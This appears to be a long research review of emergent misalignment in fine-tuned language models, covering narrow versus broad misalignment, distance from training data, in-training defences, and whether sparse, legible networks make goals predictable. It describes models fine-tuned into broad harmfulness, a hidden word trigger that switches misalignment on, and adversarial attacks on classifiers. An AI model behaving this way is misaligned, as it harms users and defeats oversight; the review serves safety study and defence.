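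Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why narrow fine-tuning generalizes by training a model to be harmful in one domain only. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Diluting the data didn't confine the misalignment to medical advice. When the bad medical advice was mixed with good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned if a sixth of the examples were bad. A dilution of one to twelve brought the rate of general misalignment down to zero, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

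What worked was a penalty on changes in behaviour elsewhere. They minimized

$$\text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{divergence from the original model on other subjects}$$

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network is therefore able to represent the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

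To see why, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions to the same task, using three kinds of fine-tuning. Each kind keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to one layer. The first adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the layer's activations. The other two use LoRA adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to the layer's weights. An adapter's rank, here 1 or 32, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

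They first scaled each trained change to the model up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, in that it reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change to the model.

They then tested stability by mixing noise into each trained change $x$:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

Here $y$ is noise perpendicular to $x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the result contains 80% of the original change plus 60% of the noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

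Finally, they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution. This is more informative than the reverse result, that adding the penalty makes a generally misaligned model narrowly misaligned, because the return to general misalignment happened without a penalty pushing the model there.

### The cost of an imperfect condition

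General harmfulness is plausibly simpler than harmfulness limited to medicine, which needs an exception for every other subject. It is less clear why general harmfulness should also fit the medical examples better, since a model that is harmful only on medical questions could in principle give the same medical answers.

One proposed reason is that a condition such as "only if the question is medical" sometimes misfires, and that the training loss punishes rare large mistakes more than frequent small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally harmful model gives each bad answer in the training data a probability of 50%. This costs 1 bit per answer. A narrow model gives the bad answer 60% when its condition works, but in 5% of cases it fails to recognize the question as medical and gives the bad answer only 0.1%. Its average probability is higher, at 57%, but its average cost is

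$$0.95 \times 0.74 + 0.05 \times 9.97 = 1.20 \text{ bits}$$

so training would prefer the general model.

There is a fair objection to this hypothesis. Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. A condition that treated every doubtful case as medical would almost never miss a medical question, and it still wouldn't apply to questions about boredom or world government. The explanation may have more to do with how the model learns than with the finished model. A condition probably works badly early in training, and the general solution can become stronger before the condition improves.

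Evans offered a related explanation in his interview. Fine-tuning changes the personality of the assistant that the model simulates, and the pretraining text makes some personalities more probable than others. An assistant that is malicious in many ways is a far more familiar type than one that sabotages Python code but is scrupulously ethical about everything else. He added that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours.

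### Simplicity relative to a pretrained model

Simplicity in these experiments means how little a particular pretrained model has to change to fit the new data, which is different from the shape of a boundary in input space. Unlike a generally harmful model, a narrowly harmful one needs a boundary between medical questions and all others. But pretrained models already separate medical text from other text, so there is no obvious reason for this boundary to be contorted, and the experiments didn't measure its shape. The noise test is closer to a measure of weight-space sharpness, though it perturbs only the fine-tuned part of the model.

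How much fine-tuning has to change a model depends on where the model starts. As in Carlsmith's argument about honesty, a model that already represents a concept needs little change to act on it. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution influenced the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow solution did. It also changed the model's answers about twice as much, even on medical questions. A small change in the direction of general misalignment therefore seems to have large effects.

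Pretraining is the likely source of this direction. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model that had been pretrained but not safety-trained, and it also became misaligned. The model answered everything with code, so they had to put the questions inside a programming task, which means the exact rates don't mean much.

### Loss and timing

If the general solution is the best way to fit the data, models that fit the data better should be more misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found this pattern for most of their combinations of model and dataset. They also tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one set of risky financial advice, looking for one that reached an equally low loss without the broad misalignment. On the two largest sets of questions, no run had both a lower loss than another run and an alignment score more than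 about 4 points higher out of 100. This fits the efficiency explanation, although all the schedules started from the same model and may have led to the same solution.

The timing of misalignment fits less well with the idea that being generally harmful is the easiest way to learn the task. If it were, misalignment should appear as the model learns the task. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two, both with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. In those seven runs, the models had on average already learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became measurable.

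The gap may arise partly because a small rise in misalignment is hard to detect. It may also be specific to code, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that misaligned behaviour was harder to separate from the task in models trained on medical data.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment spreads outwards from the training data and weakens with distance. They challenge the idea that different datasets all switch on the same general misalignment.

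To measure distance, they use the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. They run it on a test question $x$, record the activations $a(x)$ in a middle layer at the last word or word fragment of the question, and compare them with the average $\bar{a}$ over the questions in the fine-tuning data:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(a(x), \bar{a}\big)$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

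Li and colleagues calculated this distance for 822 questions and requests that people had put to chatbots, excluding those that left little room for a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, for 12 combinations of model and training data, and had another language model rate how harmful each answer was. In all 12 cases, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

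This is an impressive result for a quantity that anyone can compute before training. But each data point averages up to 20 questions with similar distances, so the correlation would probably be weaker for individual questions. Distance may also partly reflect how open-ended a question is. In the three advice datasets, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, and they leave more room for harmful answers. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong relation of this kind.

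The format of the training data had a large effect on misalignment. Researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, with functions that returned the advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice to a programmer. The code versions caused less misalignment on ordinary questions than the advice versions, by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had already found that the format of the question mattered too. Their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for a reply in the form of Python code.

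Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions across fine-tuning datasets. A misalignment direction is the average difference between a model's internal activations during misaligned and aligned answers. Soligo and colleagues had reported that different datasets converge on one direction, but Li and colleagues found that they didn't always do so.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
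| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice, as advice and as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Directions were similar within a format and often unrelated across formats. Removing the medical Olmo model's own direction from its activations lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

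Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give further evidence of convergence within a format. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked each version's attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how strongly they pushed the model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Restoring each version's top five heads to their original behaviour cut misalignment from 39% to 23% in the medical version, 51% to 13% in the financial and 42% to 11% in the sports. The test used only nine questions, and all three datasets consist of advice.

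Li and colleagues also reject the explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. The best-known version of that explanation is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by OpenAI's Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), which found that fine-tuning strengthens internal features associated with malicious characters. When Li and colleagues simply instructed four models to be evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the average correlation between the two was −0.75. This rules out a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not the mixture Evans described, in which a fine-tuned model sometimes answers as the old helpful assistant and sometimes as a malicious one. Distance might predict which of them answers.

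Adding a few random word fragments to a question, or paraphrasing it, changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but distance hardly predicted these changes. Li and colleagues got better predictions from a direction fitted to harmfulness scores, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so one can't use this method before training.

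### Response length

Some apparent facts about emergent misalignment have turned out to be artifacts of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment within 40 examples. It also seemed to prevent the misalignment from returning, since the second round of risky advice had little effect.

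Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again. This shows that a property with no bearing on harm can change how a model generalizes, much as format did for Li and colleagues. It doesn't cast doubt on emergent misalignment itself, because they had still reproduced the original effect. They also looked for a sudden internal change at the onset of misalignment, which earlier work had reported, and found none that consistently matched the model's behaviour.

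### What each explanation predicts

A developer could use the efficiency explanation to predict whether fine-tuning on a new dataset will cause general misalignment. They would train two small adapters, one with the KL penalty and one without, and compare their loss, size and stability. If the general solution is better on all three, ordinary fine-tuning will probably find it. This comparison doesn't require training the final model, but it doesn't predict which questions will get harmful answers.

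Distance from the fine-tuning data can rank test questions by expected misalignment, but it can't predict whether fine-tuning will cause any. In its main form, the measure uses only the questions in the fine-tuning data, not the answers. Betley and colleagues' secure-code dataset contains the same 6,000 requests as their insecure-code dataset, so every test question is equally far from both. Yet only the insecure one causes emergent misalignment.

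The two explanations are compatible, because training may favour a general solution whose effects are strongest near the training data. The disagreement is over whether there is one general misalignment, as the convergence result suggested, or a different one for each kind of data. Li and colleagues' results across formats are good evidence against a single direction, but they don't show that the narrow solution is ever more efficient than the general one.

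Their rewritten datasets would be a good way to test whether efficiency explains the effect of format. One could train a narrow and a general solution on the same bad medical advice, once written as advice and once as code, and compare how much better the general solution does in each format. If its advantage shrinks along with the misalignment, efficiency can explain the effect. If its advantage stays the same while the model gives fewer harmful answers to ordinary questions, distance has an effect that efficiency doesn't explain.

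Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can also give a model a hidden trigger, so that it is misaligned only when a certain word appears in the question. Adding that word may barely change a question's distance from the training data, so distance may not explain the change in behavior. The efficiency explanation fits this case more easily if the training data also contains good answers to questions without the word, because a generally harmful model would have a high loss on those examples.

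A single overall score would not be enough for any such test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. Two datasets could therefore cause the same amount of misalignment but different kinds.

### The cost of containing the spread

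Companies that let customers fine-tune their models want to prevent broad misalignment without blocking legitimate changes. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this during training. Two of them penalize change, one in the model's predictions (the KL penalty) and the other in its internal activations.

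Two other methods supply the harmful trait from outside, so that fitting the training data depends less on encoding the trait in the weights. During training, one adds a vector for "evil" to the activations, and the other uses the prompt to instruct the model to be evil. The remaining methods mix 5% harmless examples into the training data. These are either chosen at random or limited to non-refusals to which misaligned models assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does.

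The table averages results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over four harmful datasets (code, law, medicine and security), with one training run per dataset.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained domain | Incoherent, general questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
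| "Evil" vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| "Evil" instruction | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

A high figure in the middle column is good here, because it means the model still learned what the data taught. The KL penalty nearly eliminated general misalignment but also halved learning in the trained domain. Learning fell partly because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data itself. Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to other subjects, where it doesn't directly oppose the task.

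The same KL penalty can block harmless learning. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning got 30 to 38% of these problems right, and fine-tuning with the penalty got at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. The "evil" vector didn't interfere with either task, but it did interfere with reinforcement learning, where a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 91% without the vector and didn't rise with it.

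Selected harmless examples gave the best compromise, though over 13% of answers to general questions were still incoherent. Stopping training early takes fewer resources, and Schreiber and Goldstein recommend it because misalignment appeared late in their runs. Betley and colleagues doubted that it would work because their Qwen model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment appeared.

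A model that rarely gives misaligned answers can also still have a tendency toward misalignment. Some of the models that Soligo and colleagues trained with a weak KL penalty seemed perfectly safe on general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained change. Similarly, Schreiber and Goldstein found that one of their early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version when given adversarial prompts. Even Soligo and colleagues' properly narrow models reverted when training continued without the penalty, so a company would have to keep its defence in place through any further training on the same data.

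## Whether legible structure would make goals predictable

Even a model that shows no broad misalignment in tests may behave badly in situations nobody has tested. Developers might foresee this if they trained models to have legible structure, meaning an internal organization that people can read and use to predict behaviour. They would do so with a penalty or constraint that favours such structure. The case for this rests on four premises:

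1. A training penalty can reach the structure that governs a model's goals.
2. The penalized model really becomes readable.
3. What people read in the model during training still governs its behaviour after a distribution shift.
4. A goal that people can foresee is worth having even if it is the wrong one.

There is some evidence for each, but it comes mostly from image classifiers and small models of computer code, not from agents.

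### Whether a penalty can reach a goal

Rewarding good behaviour doesn't determine which goal a model learns, because several goals can earn the same reward in training. The impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out a penalty on a network's internals as a remedy, because such a penalty would favour some of the equally successful agents over others. But nothing in the proof suggests that the penalty would favour the agents with the intended goal.

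Penalizing boundary curvature seems unlikely to make goals predictable, since agents with different goals can have equally smooth boundaries around their training inputs. This is a serious objection to applying the evidence about decision boundaries to goals, and none of the boundary experiments resolves it. Penalties on weights or internal activations are more likely to work, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. In the fine-tuning experiments, a penalty steered a model towards a narrow generalization instead of a broad one, but it applied to the model's predictions rather than its structure.

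### Image changes that people can see

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more readable in the limited sense that a person can see why an attack on them works. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an attack by Mądry and colleagues on an adversarially trained digit classifier. When allowed to change the image enough, the attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this on people. Their photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1. The typical straight-line distance between two photographs is about 130, and random changes of length up to 30 don't affect what people see. They trained ResNet-50s either in the ordinary way or adversarially, with changes of length up to 1, 3 or 10. They attacked each network with changes of length up to 50,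 concentrating on those up to 30.

The viewers were 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 200 milliseconds. The viewer then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab, with no time limit. Varying the display time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Changes designed to fool the ordinary network hardly affected people. But when changes of length 30 came from the network trained with length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes targeted a particular category, such as fish for a picture of a dog, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same limit, had no effect.

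A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture, would alter each colour value by about 0.08, or 20 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. Changes of this length are much larger than those in most attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, and ten times the length used in training. To misclassify pictures as often as the network did, people needed changes about twice as large. Training with length 1 made the network's errors less like people's. Training with length 10 didn't bring them clearly closer than length 3 did, and it produced changes that disrupted people less.

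The result held for unusual starting pictures. The intended category got 51% of answers for new kinds of pictures of the same animals, 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and 70% for pure noise.

Gaziv and colleagues give good evidence that adversarial training moves a classifier's categories closer to human ones, so a person who looks at an altered picture can often guess the network's answer. But agreement about what a picture shows doesn't reveal how the network reaches its answer. A person can also agree with an agent about which objects are crosses without knowing whether the agent seeks them.

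A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that if people have adversarial examples too, using their judgements as training labels may be risky. A powerful search might find bad plans that look good to both the model and its overseers.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, how a network computes its outputs. It is difficult in ordinary networks because nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and a single unit often takes part in many unrelated computations.

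Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid the problem during training. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This hard limit serves the same purpose as a penalty.

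To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do it well with every other unit frozen at its average value. When the sparse model and an ordinary model predicted code equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

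One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

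Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser made it more readable but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

To use less compute, the researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. They suggest using this method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking, which would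 be much closer to the first premise than the choice of quotation mark is.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of these models' nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Networks that only look readable

A training penalty could reward the appearance of simplicity, and people can also fool themselves when they interpret a network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical error, found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.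 They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

Gao and colleagues give a partial answer. Their circuits are sufficient for the task, because it still works when they freeze everything else, and necessary, because removing the circuit's few parts badly damages performance. They limited the number of weights during training and measured circuit size only afterwards, so training did not directly reward small circuits or ways of gaming the measure.

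Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test. They worked through only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Some concepts were still spread over several units.

### Reading a rule before a shift

Another of these circuits gives the most direct evidence that an interpretation can still hold after a distribution shift. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens (words, symbols and fragments of words) so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough.

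Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 15%. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 20%, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 10% and the model closes only one. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before an ordinary list should make the model close two brackets when only one is needed.

Both errors occurred when the researchers tried such inputs. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the weakness found by reading the sparse model wasn't unique to it. Reading the circuit made it possible to predict where the rule, which is a shortcut, would fail, although being legible didn't make the rule correct.

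Other interpretations have proved less reliable. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of each closing bracket whose opening bracket came at least 10 positions earlier. The researchers then simplified part of a model using common interpretability methods and checked whether the simplified version made the same predictions as the original.

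A simplified version of the model, with the signals that guide its second attention layer reduced to four dimensions, matched the original almost perfectly on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Anyone relying on it would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did. Another simplified version, in which each position attended to only one earlier position, matched the original well except on deeper nesting. There it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75% right, so it would have made the original seem to generalize slightly better than it did.

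Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and then tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that need a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for predictions with many local clues.

If researchers find no circuit for deception in a simplified copy of a model, they have evidence only about the copy, and the original may still have one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the proxy fidelity problem.

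Sparse training may help because people can read the network itself instead of a simplified copy, which would explain why the bracket-counting forecast succeeded. But Gao and colleagues still had to remove some redundant parts of the bracket-counting circuit by hand and rescale others. They also designed the inputs on which they predicted errors, so the forecast was not a blind prediction about a shift someone else had chosen.

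### Drift towards a default output

Some behaviour after a shift is predictable without examining the network's internals. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that as inputs grow less familiar, a network's outputs often move towards one constant answer. That answer is roughly the one that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on three landbirds for every waterbird, the constant answer is "75% landbird, 25% waterbird".

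They tested networks on eight datasets. The shifts included:

- corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs
- sketches and artworks of ImageNet objects
- clip art of furniture, after training on product photographs
- skin images from patients in other countries
- blurred faces, for a network that estimates age
- Amazon reviews by new users.

The other two datasets contained new subclasses of familiar classes. To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a separate simple model to tell the new data from the training data. The more easily it did so, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant answer. For the Amazon reviews, however, they kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, which may have exaggerated the effect.

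Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. In trained networks, the constants alone produced an output close to the best single answer for all inputs.

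The exceptions fit this explanation. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits strengthened the internal signals, and the outputs moved away from the default. Specks of random noise on faces had a similar effect. The network estimated higher ages for noisier pictures, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

A constant answer is predictable because it ignores the input, and it is usually wrong for the same reason. A classifier that always favours "landbird" is wrong about every waterbird. Its answer can still be useful if its designers choose the default well. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is

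$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

so the default is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers, whose training never rewards abstaining, almost never did.

This drift toward a default output probably doesn't help much with goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin still got past the obstacles, so it was clearly responding to its input. A wall without a coin beside it, or a duck on a lawn, is a new combination of familiar parts, and those parts can still produce strong signals. The most dangerous shifts may be those in which the system stays competent instead of falling back on a default. Kang and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

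### Whether a foreseeable wrong goal is useful

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in an essay that understanding models from the inside would make it much easier to limit the kinds of mistakes they might make. He notes that some companies avoid AI in finance and safety-critical work because they can't set such limits. This supports the fourth premise, since a bank can plan only for weaknesses it knows about.

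Predicting an agent's goal could also help developers fix it. A developer who knew that the CoinRun agent would run to the wall could have moved the coin in a few training levels, a change that greatly improved the agent's behaviour when it was tried. The objection that a readable rule may still be a shortcut is correct, but it doesn't defeat the argument if developers can read the shortcut in time to fix it.

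Predicting a system's wrong goal is much less useful when developers can't act on the prediction. The system may already be in use, or the goal may matter in situations that nobody can avoid or reproduce in training. Attackers who can read a weakness in the system's structure can also exploit it, as the bracket example shows.

Legibility could also make a wrong goal more likely. A limit on the number of weights favours rules that need few connections, and for some networks such a rule might be "go to red things" rather than "go to crosses". Developers would then have a model that was easier to predict but less likely to do what they wanted. The value of that exchange depends on how much they trust the prediction, because a confident but mistaken prediction could be worse than having no prediction at all.

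### How complete an account researchers expect

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

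The company Goodfire is more optimistic, arguing that the neurons of language models are "already clean", according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single function. If that holds more widely, developers may not need costly sparse training to get interpretable parts. But knowing what each neuron does on familiar text isn't enough to establish what it will do on unfamiliar text.

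The four-premise argument doesn't require a complete account of the model. It is enough to find the part that selects the model's goal and to know that nothing else will override it after a shift. Knowing this is hard because ruling out every other influence requires knowing a lot about the rest of the model. Monitoring a model while it works avoids some of this difficulty, since the monitor reads the model's internal state after the shift has happened, but the warning comes much later than a forecast made during training.

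### A test with forecasts made in advance

These studies examine the premises separately. A direct test would be to train agents with and without a legibility constraint and have people record forecasts of each agent's goals before putting the agents in new situations.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes would be a good place to start, because agents there made different choices even when their training runs differed only in random seed. A forecast based only on training history, like Brown and Young's, would be the same for all of these agents, so telling them apart would require examining each one. Sparse networks might make it easy to see, for example, whether an agent detects yellow through the red or the green channel of the image.

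One could train 100 sparse agents and 100 ordinary ones, making the sparse networks wider so that both groups earn the same reward in training. A third group could have a different constraint that reduces ability about as much as sparsity does but isn't meant to make the networks easier to read. Forecasters would examine each network for a fixed time and write down the probability that the agent will choose each object in a list of new pairs. Another group of forecasters would see only the agent's behaviour in training. To check for spurious findings, some forecasters would unknowingly receive a different agent's network.

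The constraint may change the goals themselves, and the scoring has to allow for this. Suppose 60% of the ordinary agents prefer colour to shape, but 90% of the sparse ones do. Someone who forecasts "colour" for every agent would then be right more often for the sparse group, without reading anything. The fair measure is how much the forecasters improve on the best single forecast for each group.

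The test mazes should range from slightly to very unfamiliar, and forecasters should also predict when an agent will stop pursuing any goal. If the forecasters did well in familiar mazes but no better than the group forecast in new ones, that would count against the third premise. If they did equally well with ordinary networks, the constraint would be unnecessary. If they did well only with the sparse agents, that would support the first three premises, at least for small agents in mazes. To test the fourth, developers would also need to use the forecasts to choose extra training levels, then check whether the agents pursue the intended goal more often than agents given the same number of random extra levels.
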